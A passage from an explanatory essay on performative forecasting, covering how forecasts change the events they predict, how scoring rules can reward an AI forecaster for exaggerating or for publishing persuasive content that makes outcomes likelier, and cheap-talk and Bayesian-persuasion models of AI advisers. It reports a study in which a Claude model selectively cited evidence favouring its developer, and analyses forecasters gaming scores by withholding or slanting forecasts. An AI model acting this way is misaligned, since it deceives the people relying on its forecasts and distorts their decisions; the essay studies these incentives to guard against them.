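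The researchers then ran a voting game with 1,171 people to see whether such impressions affect behaviour. In each round, players joined one of two teams, saw a forecast and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Players were less likely to vote the further the forecast probability of winning was from 50%. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, but it ranged only from 40% to 60%, which would have made an effect harder to find.

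Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, replied that the survey showed that people were underconfident. This is true of their probability estimates, since people who saw 87% put the candidate's chance at 70% on average. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that the two findings are compatible, because someone who treats 75% as 65% may still picture an easy victory. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020).

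Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities make people expect a more lopsided result, but they found no significant change in people's intention to vote (854 participants, p = 0.13). Urminsky pointed out that the misperception is small in close races, where a few abstentions could matter, and large in one-sided races, where it would take a great many to change the result. One *Projecting Confidence* author replied that 93% of people in their survey said they would vote whatever they saw, which is why the game made voting cost money. Gelman agreed with both teams that probabilities affect perceptions, but he didn't know whether the effect could swing an election.

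Some evidence comes from real elections. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls record votes already cast and leave much less doubt than a forecast does, so a forecast would probably have a much smaller effect. In US survey data going back to 1952, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but this is only a correlation.

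*Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* accepts that the researchers' work cannot establish whether forecasts decided the 2016 presidential election. Later elections may not settle the question either. A paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Westwood, quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argues that presidential elections are too rare even to show which forecasters are accurate.

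In the tram vote, the direction of the effect matters as much as its size. Suppose a confident forecast leads one Yes supporter in a hundred to stay at home and has no effect on No supporters. With 200,000 voters and an expected Yes share of 50.8%, as in the earlier example, the share falls to about 50.5% and the chance of passing drops from about 60% to 57%. An operator that inflated its forecast to help the Yes campaign would have harmed it. A bandwagon effect would help the campaign instead, and an operator that doesn't know which effect is stronger can't be sure that publishing a higher number helps its client.

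Traders' reactions to a forecast are easier to predict, because a higher probability makes a contract look more valuable. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts incorrectly and gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. On PredictIt, the odds of a Republican victory rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that the forecast moved both markets. Financial experts thought little else could explain the movement in bonds, but the partial counts were public and some traders may have misread them on their own.

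### What people do when they think an AI has predicted them

A forecast about one person could work differently, because that person alone determines whether it comes true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied this with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew the contents were already fixed, but not what the prediction was. Whatever was in Box B, taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

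In the first study, 41% of participants who were told that an AI had predicted their choice took only Box B and gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. The gap was wider in a second, larger study, where 42% to 45% gave up the dollar under the AI label and 15% did with the wheel. Across the two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, although no AI had predicted anything.

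People who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as more accurate than the others did. Naito and Shirado think the difference came from how people reasoned, with some treating their own choice as evidence of what the AI must have predicted and others treating the prediction as already fixed. The effect is not limited to AI predictions. In a further study with imagined situations, such as a job interview, a prediction by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect (37%) than one by an AI (27%), and both were well above the 11% with no prediction.

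In the last study, participants played the game for five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For half of them the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half that they would take only Box B. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because the first group learned that Box B was always empty and increasingly took both boxes.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It happened because the prediction set the payoffs and people adapted to them. Perdomo and colleagues describe the same effect in lending. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. None of this shows that voters would react to a published 60% in the same way, since nobody in the experiment saw a forecast before choosing.

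### Which events are easiest to move

An event is easier to change when fewer people have to act differently and when they give up less by doing so. No study has measured different kinds of events on one scale, so the order in this table, from hardest to easiest to change, is a judgement based on how a forecast could affect each kind.

| Event | What would have to change | Likely influence of a forecast |
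|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | The atmosphere | None |
| A national election | Very many decisions about whether and how to vote | Small, in an uncertain direction |
| A close city referendum | A few hundred or a few thousand votes | Small, but possibly enough |
| Traffic on a side road | Drivers' routes, at almost no cost to them | Large if most drivers use one app |
| A bank run, or the price in a thinly traded market | The actions of people who lose money by reacting late | Large near a tipping point |
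| Whether someone says a particular word | One person's choice | Almost complete if that person sees the forecast and wants to change the outcome |

Coinbase's earnings call in October 2025 is a real example of the last row. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out a list of words, including "Bitcoin" and "Web3", because people on prediction markets had bet on whether anyone would say them during the call. This took a few seconds and cost the company nothing. Armstrong could decide the outcome himself, and anyone who had bet against those words lost.

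Whether a forecast can change the event depends on the exact question. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note that feedback from forecasts is less common in weather prediction than in fields such as medicine or product recommendation. A rain forecast can't cause rain, but it can keep people away from a park, so a bet on tomorrow's park attendance is much easier to influence than a bet on the weather. Climate forecasts, by contrast, may lead governments to change policies that affect the climate decades later.

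### Forecasts meant to change behaviour

Some forecasters want to influence the event they predict. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, so that staff can give them extra care. Fybish and Susnjak use these models as an example of a self-negating forecast, because the prediction turns out wrong if the care works and the patient stays well. Similarly, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend more on helping them. A health warning about an epidemic is also meant to influence the event it predicts.

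A poor accuracy record can therefore be a sign of success. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the readmission models with models that predict death, for which a good accuracy record can hide harm. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm the forecast, although the patient might have survived with treatment.

Researchers disagree about what a forecaster should do with this influence. In Fybish and Susnjak's account, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi describes one camp that welcomes a forecast's effect on events when it is beneficial and another that wants forecasters to correct for it. Khosrowi finds both positions unsatisfactory because the first lets a forecaster's values shape the forecasts, which can damage trust in them, and the second may give up a useful way to prevent harm.

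An operator with an outside stake could use the first camp's position to defend an exaggerated forecast as a public service. In the hospital, everyone involved wants the patient to stay well and knows that the forecast is meant to prompt action. But the finance office asked for a probability to put in a budget, and voters on the tram question disagree about which outcome a forecaster should encourage.

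## Does rewarding accuracy also reward influencing the outcome?

A forecaster with no bet, client or opinion on the tram referendum can still gain by influencing the result. Accuracy scores are better on average when an event is easier to predict, so anything that makes the result more predictable improves the forecaster's expected score. Persuasive content can do this, and so can a bold forecast if voters react to it.

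### When the forecast is the only influence

Suppose that the system publishes no articles but that voters follow its forecast closely. Every ten points in the published forecast p add five points to the true chance that the tram measure passes:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The honest forecast is 60%, because publishing it leaves the true chance at 60%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.24. For any forecast p, the expected loss is

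f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected loss falls steadily as p rises, so the best report is 100%. The true chance is then 80% and the expected loss is 0.20. The forecaster overstates the chance by 20 points and still has a lower expected loss than it would by being honest.

Publishing a forecast of 100% raises the chance of the predicted vote from 60% to 80%. This makes the vote easier to predict, so the part of the loss due to uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The penalty for misreporting is the square of the 20-point gap between the forecast and the new chance, or 0.04. Overall, the forecaster's loss falls by 0.04.

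A weaker reaction leads to a much smaller exaggeration. If ten points in the forecast add only two points to the true chance, and the honest forecast is still 60%, then

f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p.

The best report is now about 63.3%, which makes the true chance about 60.7%. The forecaster's score improves by less than 0.001, and the finance office would hardly notice the difference in its budget.

Honesty still isn't quite the best policy in this case, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. Publishing 61% instead of 60% raises the true chance to 60.2%. This cuts the uncertainty by about 0.0004, while the penalty for the remaining gap of 0.8 points is only about 0.00006. The forecaster should keep exaggerating until the two effects balance, which happens when

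p − f(p) = b(p − 0.5),

where b is the slope of f, or how far the true chance moves for each point in the forecast. The exaggeration therefore grows with the forecaster's influence and with the distance of its report from 50%. In the first example the two effects never balance. The expected loss keeps falling as the forecast rises, so the best report is 100%.

The logarithmic score leads to a less extreme report. With the stronger reaction, the best report is about 82%, which is 11 points above the true chance of about 71%. Reporting 100% is never best while the measure could still fail, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

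### How general the problem is

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues then proved that for every strictly proper rule and any honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, the public could react in a way that makes some other forecast score better. This holds even when only one honest forecast exists and the public's reaction is mild.

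If the public's reaction to a forecast is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best forecast is also honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. The best forecast is honest only by coincidence, such as when the public's reaction is perfectly flat at that point.

The earlier bank example shows how harmful the best-scoring forecast can be. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% for a run on the bank had the same expected Brier loss, 0.09. A forecaster optimized only for its score should instead publish 100%, which would raise the true chance of a run to 94.6% and reduce the expected loss to 0.054, the lowest possible.

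For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier loss, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues limits the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance to half the slope. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by two points, the slope is 0.2 and the error can't exceed ten points. In simulations where the true chance changed linearly with the forecast, the worst-case error reached the limit of half the slope for slopes up to 0.5. It shrank for steeper slopes, partly because a report can't go above 100%.

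The researchers also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated reaction, and 948 finished in time. In those runs, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.1 is roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The errors varied widely, and they depended more on the location of the honest forecast than on the strength of the reaction, which explained only a small part of the variation (a correlation of 0.31).

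These figures describe an invented world in which forecasts often strongly influence the outcome, and Oesterheld and colleagues call it a toy setting. The research on real elections suggests that voters react much less to forecasts, so a tram forecast would probably be closer to the second calculation than the first. A traffic app that most drivers use, or a forecast that traders in a small market rely on, could be closer to the first.

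Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a principal who knows the steepest possible slope can choose a different scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to the truth as the principal likes. Their rule's rewards grow exponentially with the forecast probability, so accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. A model trained this way might become much worse at forecasting close votes. Every rule that tightly limits the error has this drawback.

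The repair also does not make the forecaster neutral about the outcome. If several honest forecasts are possible, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest. The exponential rule favours the highest, so the forecaster always has a reason to want the event to happen.

No proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes when there are three or more possible outcomes, as in a referendum that could pass, fail or be invalid because of low turnout. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is roughly proportional to that influence. To get more accurate forecasts, the principal then has to reduce the influence or change how the forecaster learns, for instance through repeated retraining.

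### When the system also publishes content

A system that both forecasts and persuades can publish articles that change the vote and then forecast the result honestly. Its expected Brier loss is q(1 − q), where q is the true probability of the forecast outcome after the articles have had their effect.

If the articles raise the measure's chance from 60% to 80%, the expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.16. If they lower the chance to 40%, the expected loss stays at 0.24. Rewarding accuracy therefore also rewards the system for making the likelier outcome even more likely. The forecast is correct whether or not the system influenced the outcome, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the influence.

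When a harmful event is already more likely than not, a forecaster may find it easier to improve its expected score by making the event more likely than by helping to prevent it. Suppose a health department asks for the chance of a measles outbreak, and the honest answer is 60%. Articles that discourage vaccination and raise the chance to 80% would lower the forecaster's expected loss from 0.24 to 0.16. Articles that encourage vaccination and lower the chance to 50% would raise the expected loss to 0.25, and they would improve the score only if they brought the chance below 40%.

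Publishing a forecast that it can't revise gives the system a stake in one outcome, even if it had none before. If it has published 60%, raising the true chance to 80% lowers its expected penalty by 0.04 instead of 0.08, because the forecast is now too low. Lowering the true chance to 40% raises the expected penalty by 0.04.

That stake is equivalent to a bet. Suppose the finance office pays for accuracy, deducting $1,000 for each unit of Brier loss. With a fixed forecast of 60%, the deduction is $160 if the measure passes and $360 if it fails. The forecaster is $200 better off if the measure passes, as if it owned 200 contracts that each paid $1 on passage. A forecast of 40% is like owning 200 contracts on failure, and a forecast of 50% gives it no stake.

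### Accuracy compared with a bet

An operator that owns 1,000 one-dollar contracts on passage gains $200 in expected value when the chance rises from 60% to 80%. Under the finance office's payment scheme, the same increase is worth $80 to a forecaster that can update its forecast. The gap depends on the assumed $1,000 rate, but accuracy payments also differ from bets in two other ways.

A bet can be as large as the market allows, while an accuracy payment has a ceiling. A forecaster that starts at 60% can't save more than 0.24 points, or $240, on a single question. If its score is an average over 1,000 questions, changing the outcome of one vote hardly affects it. The incentive is stronger when the same articles influence the outcomes of many questions, such as the vote, the turnout and the mayor's re-election.

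The rewards also grow differently. Each extra percentage point is worth $10 to the owner of the contracts, but its value to the forecaster rises from about $2 when the chance is 60% to about $6 when it is 80%. The table compares these gains with the cost of producing the content, assuming each point costs $4.

| Chance raised from 60% to | Gain in accuracy payment | Gain on 1,000 contracts | Cost of content |
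|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $30 | $100 | $40 |
| 80% | $80 | $200 | $80 |
| 90% | $150 | $300 | $120 |
| 100% | $240 | $400 | $160 |

The bettor profits from even a small push, but the forecaster would lose money on a push to 70%, break even at 80% and profit beyond that. An operator whose content has little effect may therefore have no reason to interfere, but may gain one as its models become more persuasive.

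Which outcome a bettor profits from also depends on the contracts they own. Someone who owns contracts on failure profits by lowering the chance of success from 60% to 40%, a change that would not benefit an accurate forecaster.

Other traders give only limited protection against this kind of interference. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites laboratory research in which traders anticipated a manipulator's biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. But the paper itself studies traders who manipulate whatever determines a contract's payout, and finds that they take money from other traders and make prices in the underlying market less informative. Misleading orders leave a contract's true value unchanged, so better-informed traders can profit by correcting the price. But if articles have changed the vote, the new price is correct and those traders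 have no error to correct.

### What a push has to cost

A constant cost of $4 per point is a simplification, because each further point in the tram vote takes more converts as the Yes side's lead grows. In the earlier example, a chatbot held 4,000 conversations the day before the vote and raised the chance of a Yes from about 60% to 64%. At $1,000 per unit of Brier loss, this would save the forecaster about $10, so the forecaster would profit only if each conversation cost less than about a quarter of a cent. The owner of 1,000 contracts would profit only if each cost less than about one cent.

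Getting to 80% would take about 23,000 conversations, more than a tenth of the electorate, and the accuracy reward would be about a third of a cent per conversation. If the operator had to pay voters for their time, as the persuasion experiments did, neither the forecaster nor the bettor would come close to breaking even. But if a campaign offered a $100,000 success fee for passing the measure, a four-point increase in its chance of passing would be worth $4,000, or a dollar per conversation.

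Influencing an outcome takes the least effort when the system would be writing the content anyway. If a newspaper has already ordered an article on the tram, making it slightly more favourable takes no extra work, so any gain in forecast accuracy makes the change worthwhile. The operator also pays the computing bills, so a model rewarded only for accuracy in training has no expense to weigh against its score unless the developer adds a penalty. This doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit the incentive.

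*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) formalizes the argument about costs. In its model, two employees work on a project and also trade in a market on whether it will succeed. Each week they choose whether to work hard, and their combined effort determines the chance of success. When working hard and slacking have different costs, within a certain range, both employees trade honestly and put in the same effort as they would without the market. When the costs are equal, they may trade dishonestly and change how hard they work.

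This result is less reassuring for a dual-role system than for an office. Working hard takes more effort than slacking, but an article for the tram takes about as much effort to generate as one against it, which is close to the case where the guarantee fails. Even where the guarantee holds, it means only that the market won't make behaviour worse. In the model, employees who find hard work unpleasant slack with or without a market.

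### Paying forecasters not to do harm

A principal that prefers one outcome can design a scoring rule that never rewards a forecaster for causing the other. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such a rule principal-aligned. They give two examples of the problem it addresses: a market on terrorist attacks could give a trader a reason to carry one out, and a company's internal market on a product launch could encourage sabotage. Di and colleagues recall that the US Congress shut down a proposed market on terrorist attacks because of this concern.

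Suppose that the city wants its tram line to open on time and asks an engineer for the chance that it will. The honest answer is 30%. Under the Brier loss, the engineer could save 0.12 by causing delays that reduce the chance to 10%. The city can prevent this by adding a bonus, equal to one full unit of Brier loss, whenever the line opens on time. Honesty is still the engineer's best policy, since the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. The expected payoff of an honest forecast becomes

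q − q(1 − q) = q²,

which falls whenever the chance q falls. The engineer now loses 0.08 by reducing the chance from 30% to 10%.

A smaller bonus wouldn't always be enough. If the bonus were half a unit, an engineer who believed that the chance was 10% would still gain by making the delay certain. The bonus has to be as large as the maximum Brier loss.

Preventing sabotage costs more when several forecasters could cause harm. An ordinary prediction market can keep its total payments low by paying each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast. But someone who has just lowered the predicted chance that the line opens on time profits from a delay. If ten engineers could each delay the line, the city may have to give each of them a stake in its success large enough to outweigh any gain from a delay. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned scheme can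 cost on the order of n times as much as one without this protection.

This is a worst-case result, and it depends on how strong the incentive for honesty has to be, since without a minimum the principal could shrink every payment to almost nothing. In a published correction, Shi and colleagues define that strength by comparing a truthful report with a fixed answer that ignores the evidence. For every such answer, there must be some belief under which the truthful report earns at least a set amount more. They find a similar cost when the principal's preferences are uncertain or when forecasters can take only certain actions.

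The referendum is harder because the city has no agreed preference for the rule to follow. A neutral rule would give an honest forecaster the same expected payoff whatever the true chance was, but no strictly proper rule can do this. If the chance moves from 60% to 80%, the expected payoff from still reporting 60% changes in a straight line. Reporting 80% must then earn more than reporting 60%, or the forecaster would have no reason to switch. The expected payoff from honest forecasts therefore curves upwards as the chance changes, so it can't be the same for every chance. The principal can choose which outcome the rule favours, but it can't make the forecaster indifferent while also rewarding accuracy.

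A similar problem arises when the forecaster both recommends an action and predicts its result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case where the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. On a version of the Brier score where 1 is perfect, an honest prediction earns 1 if the expert recommends the bad action, but only 0.25 if the expert recommends the best action and it has four equally likely outcomes. An expert who wants the highest score should therefore recommend the bad action. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes this as a fundamental conflict of interest and proposes competition between forecasters as a remedy.

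Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. The expert then wants the project to succeed, and the price at which it stops buying shares reveals how valuable it expects the project to be. The principal has to ban bets against the project so that no expert can profit from its failure. The principal also learns less, because the payments can't reward the expert for reporting anything beyond the project's expected value, such as how uncertain the results are.

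### When the forecaster already has a stake

Shi and colleagues deal with incentives that the scoring rule itself creates. Boutilier considers forecasters who have a stake before anyone asks them for a forecast, such as a weather forecaster who receives a kickback if the mayor rents a banquet hall, and points out that the earlier work leaves out such interests.

The solution is to deduct the forecaster's stake in the decision from the payment. Suppose the kickback is $100 and the mayor pays for accuracy at the finance office's rate, $1,000 per unit of Brier loss. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% but reports 66%, to get past the mayor's 65% threshold, loses $3.60 in expected accuracy payments and gains $100. If the mayor's contract deducts $100 whenever the ceremony takes place in the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and the forecaster again does best by reporting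 honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal must have this form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold in advance.

The forecaster might refuse this contract. If the mayor seems likely to rent the hall anyway, the forecaster can earn the full $100 by staying silent. To guarantee a forecast, the mayor may have to pay extra, up to the largest difference the decision could make to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult experts whose interests match their own or are small compared with the decision's stakes. The alternative is an expert who cannot refuse, such as an employee whose job includes forecasting.

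The mayor also has to know the size of the kickback. Suppose it could be anywhere from $80 to $120. If the mayor deducts $80 and the true figure is $120, the forecaster still gains $40 from a rental. At $1,000 per unit of Brier loss, this is enough to offset the expected penalty for exaggerating by up to 20 points. The mayor can limit the damage by making the payment most sensitive to errors near 65%, since an exaggeration matters only if it changes the decision.

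With a dual-role system, the finance office could in principle deduct whatever the operator stands to gain if the tram measure passes. It would need to know about the operator's clients, bets and shareholdings, most of which are private. If a campaign had promised the operator $100,000 for a victory, the office would have to deduct $100,000, so it would also need a contract under which the operator might owe it money.

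Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, examine what happens when the principal can't identify and cancel the stakes in this way. In their main example, a city asks several experts about the risk of a hurricane and spends more on flood barriers the higher their average estimate is. Some of the experts have ties to construction companies, while others own property that the barriers would devalue. The researchers prove that no finite budget for paying the experts can rule out manipulation. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest distortion of the city's spending that any scheme can guarantee is

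(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the total size of the outside stakes, β is the budget for paying the experts, ℓ is how strongly spending responds to their average estimate, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, and doubling the city's responsiveness quadruples it. A payment scheme that concentrates its rewards where the decision is most sensitive to the forecasts comes close to this limit.

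Consulting more experts helps because each then has less influence on the average. But the formula assumes that the total stake is fixed, which wouldn't be true if the city consulted twenty copies of one operator's model. Every copy would have the operator's stake, and the operator could skew all their answers in the same direction.

Bribes are easier to prevent than stakes that the experts already have, because the principal can make bribery unprofitable. With a large enough budget, the principal can pay experts so much for honest forecasts that a bribe would have to exceed what the decision is worth to the briber. Wüthrich and colleagues find that the budget has to grow in proportion to what the briber stands to gain. A finance office that spends a few thousand dollars on forecasts is therefore poorly protected against a construction company with millions at stake in the tram line, unless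 the forecasts have little effect on the office's decisions or come from many independent sources.

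## What happens to forecasts when the system is rewarded for persuading?

An operator that earns its money by changing minds has no direct reason to forecast accurately. If the Yes campaign pays it for the votes and donations it brings in, the published chance that the tram measure will pass is one more campaign message. The finance office may still learn something from the forecast. How much it learns depends on how far the operator's interests differ from its own, and on whether anyone can check what the operator publishes.

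### Claims that nobody can check

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice from an informed speaker to a listener who can't verify it. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the speaker faces no greater penalty for a false statement than for a true one. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simple version of the model that also fits the tram case. Suppose the forecaster knows the true chance of passing, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The finance office wants its budget to assume exactly that chance, but the forecaster wants it to assume a chance 12 percentage points higher.

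If the office took every forecast literally, the forecaster would add 12 points. If the office then subtracted 12, the forecaster would add 24. Only vague forecasts can stay credible. With a gap of 12 points, the forecaster can credibly send only two messages, "below 26%" and "above 26%", and the office budgets for the middle of the range, 13% or 63%. When the true chance is exactly 26%, the forecaster would like the office to assume 38%, which is halfway between 13% and 63%, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. The office learns which range the chance falls in, but it can't tell a 30% chance from a 90% one.

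If b is the gap between what the two sides want, as a fraction of the scale, the largest number of ranges the forecaster can credibly distinguish is

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

A gap of one point allows seven ranges, a gap of four points allows four ranges, and a gap of 12 points allows two. At 25 points or more there is only one range, so the office learns nothing from the forecast.

People are more trusting than this theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research in which listeners relied too heavily on speakers even when they knew the speakers' incentives. So a biased forecaster can probably mislead some of its audience with a precise number.

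Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested eight language models as speakers. Each model received the true value, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent a message. Most models stated the true value plus the bias. With a 12-point bias, the messages carried about 82% of the available information, compared with 18% in the most informative outcome the theory allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

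This exaggeration is harmless to a listener who knows its size and can subtract it, but a finance office that doesn't know about the campaign's fee can't make that correction. The test also gave the models no reason to be vague, because the simulated listener had already learned how to interpret each model's messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show what the models would do if vagueness were rewarded.

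### Persuading without a false statement

A speaker can also influence a listener by choosing which true things to reveal. In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the limits of this influence in a theory known as Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) explains that, before learning the facts, the speaker publicly commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The listener knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from whatever the speaker reveals.

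Suppose that 100 cities will vote on tram measures. Everyone knows that 30 will pass, but only the operator's model can tell which. A bank lends to a city's tram contractors if it thinks the measure has at least a 50% chance, and the operator earns a fee for each loan. It could adopt one of three rules:

- If it publishes nothing, the bank gives every measure a 30% chance and makes no loans.
- If it publishes every result, the bank makes 30 loans.
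- If it publishes a correct list of 40 measures that will fail, chosen at random from the 70 failures, the bank works out that 30 of the other 60 will pass. Each has a 50% chance, so the bank makes 60 loans.

The partial list earns the operator twice as much as full disclosure, and every statement on it is true. The bank has reasoned correctly, but it has made 30 loans that full disclosure would have prevented.

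The operator's only constraint is that the bank's beliefs must average out to its starting belief. Here, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed how to find the best rule from a graph of the sender's payoff against the listener's belief. A straight line runs from no loan at a belief of 0% to a certain loan at 50%. At the starting belief of 30%, the line's height is 0.6, which is the largest share of cities in which the operator can obtain a loan.

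The partial list has the same effect as publishing forecasts of 0% for 40 cities and 50% for the rest. Those forecasts would look honest, because half of the measures given a 50% chance would pass. They would also look skilful, with an average Brier loss of 0.15 compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 30% everywhere. Nobody outside the company would know that the model could have achieved a loss of zero.

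This works only if the operator sticks to its rule. Once it knew the results, it would be tempted to name only 20 failures and hope that the bank would lend in the other 80 cities. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the better model of AI advisers, because these advisers speak after seeing the information and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Their argument is convincing for a single conversation with a chatbot, but less convincing for a company that publishes a fixed rule for its forecasts or depends on returning customers.

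Cheng and You looked for this kind of strategy in language models. In their tests, one model sent messages meant to change another model's rating of a claim on a seven-point scale. The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, shifted the rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. Training a small model to persuade increased its three-round shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

The evidence that the models were strategically choosing what to reveal is weaker. Larger models' messages became less alike from round to round, and Cheng and You interpret this as a sign of adaptive disclosure. But a model might vary its messages just to avoid repeating itself. The claims were also debate topics with no known answer, so the experiment could not show whether a model had withheld an inconvenient fact.

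### Which forecasts, when, and with what explanation

A real forecaster has a similar choice about what to reveal. Suppose the operator's model gives the tram a 70% chance of meeting its passenger target and an 80% chance of going over budget. An operator working for the Yes campaign can publish the first forecast and withhold the second. The published forecast is the model's true estimate and will score well, while the withheld forecast won't be scored at all.

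The operator can also choose when to disclose bad news. Cheng and You describe a 2017 model by Jeffrey Ely in which bad news may arrive at any moment and the listener changes course once it seems likely enough. For example, donors might keep giving to the Yes campaign until they think it is more likely than not that the campaign has collapsed. The sender's best policy is to stay silent while their suspicion is below that level. Once suspicion reaches it, the sender starts to disclose a collapse some of the time, so that hearing nothing is mildly reassuring and the donors keep giving for longer.

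The explanation that accompanies a forecast is even harder to police, because accuracy scores don't measure it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which deliberately misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones. An explanation can also mislead through its choice of evidence. In one of the tests by Betley and colleagues, a user had been offered a better-paid but less interesting job and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more meaningful. It did so in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a user who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect a bias.

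### Spending a good record

A good record gives an operator a reputation to lose, which is a reason to trust its next forecast. It also makes a dishonest forecast more influential. Suppose the finance office's own estimate of the tram's chance is 50%, while the operator believes 60% but publishes 90%. If the office barely trusts the operator and moves a fifth of the way towards its number, the office ends up at 58%, instead of the 52% it would have reached with an honest forecast. If years of accurate forecasts have persuaded the office to move four-fifths of the way, it ends up at 82% instead of 58%.

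The 30-point exaggeration hardly damages the operator's record. Over 200 questions, it adds 0.09 ÷ 200, or 0.00045, to the expected average Brier loss. There is a 60% chance that the measure passes, in which case the record looks better than if the operator had been honest. An operator can therefore build trust with accurate forecasts about rainfall and share prices, where it has no stake, and exploit that trust when it forecasts the one vote a client cares about.

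Repeated scoring deters exaggeration when

extra chance of losing customers × value of their future business > gain from exaggerating.

If an exaggeration is worth $4,000 to the operator and the future business is worth $50,000, exaggerating is unprofitable only if it raises the chance of losing that business by more than 8 percentage points. A single wrong forecast is unlikely to raise it that much, since honest forecasts of 90% also fail one time in ten. Scoring works better against habitual exaggeration. If an operator keeps publishing 70% for events that happen 60% of the time, about 100 resolved questions are enough to distinguish the discrepancy from chance. An exaggeration of five points takes nearly 400.

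Scores therefore work well as a deterrent when an operator answers many similar questions, has a similar amount at stake in each and expects to stay in business. They work poorly when one question is worth far more than the rest, when the outcome is decades away or when the operator plans to shut down. They also fail if an operator can start again under a new name, or if it runs ten models and advertises only the one with the best record.

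Rewards for coming first also give forecasters a reason to sacrifice accuracy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. If many questions depend on the tram vote, a forecaster can answer all of them as though the measure were certain to pass. It will probably come first if the measure passes, and coming last may be no worse for it than coming second.

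One check works before the outcome is known. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculate how much a bettor could be guaranteed to win by betting against a model's own probabilities. Suppose an operator publishes a 75% chance that the tram measure will pass, but its other forecasts give a 45% chance that it passes with high turnout and a 15% chance that it passes with low turnout, which add up to only 60%. If each forecast were the price of a contract paying $1, someone who sold the first contract and bought the other two would make 15 cents whatever happened.

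An operator could avoid detection by inflating all three numbers consistently. An inconsistency also doesn't prove manipulation. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial inconsistencies in language models' forecasts of stock returns, and irrelevant details in the question could make them ten times larger.

### Training models to persuade

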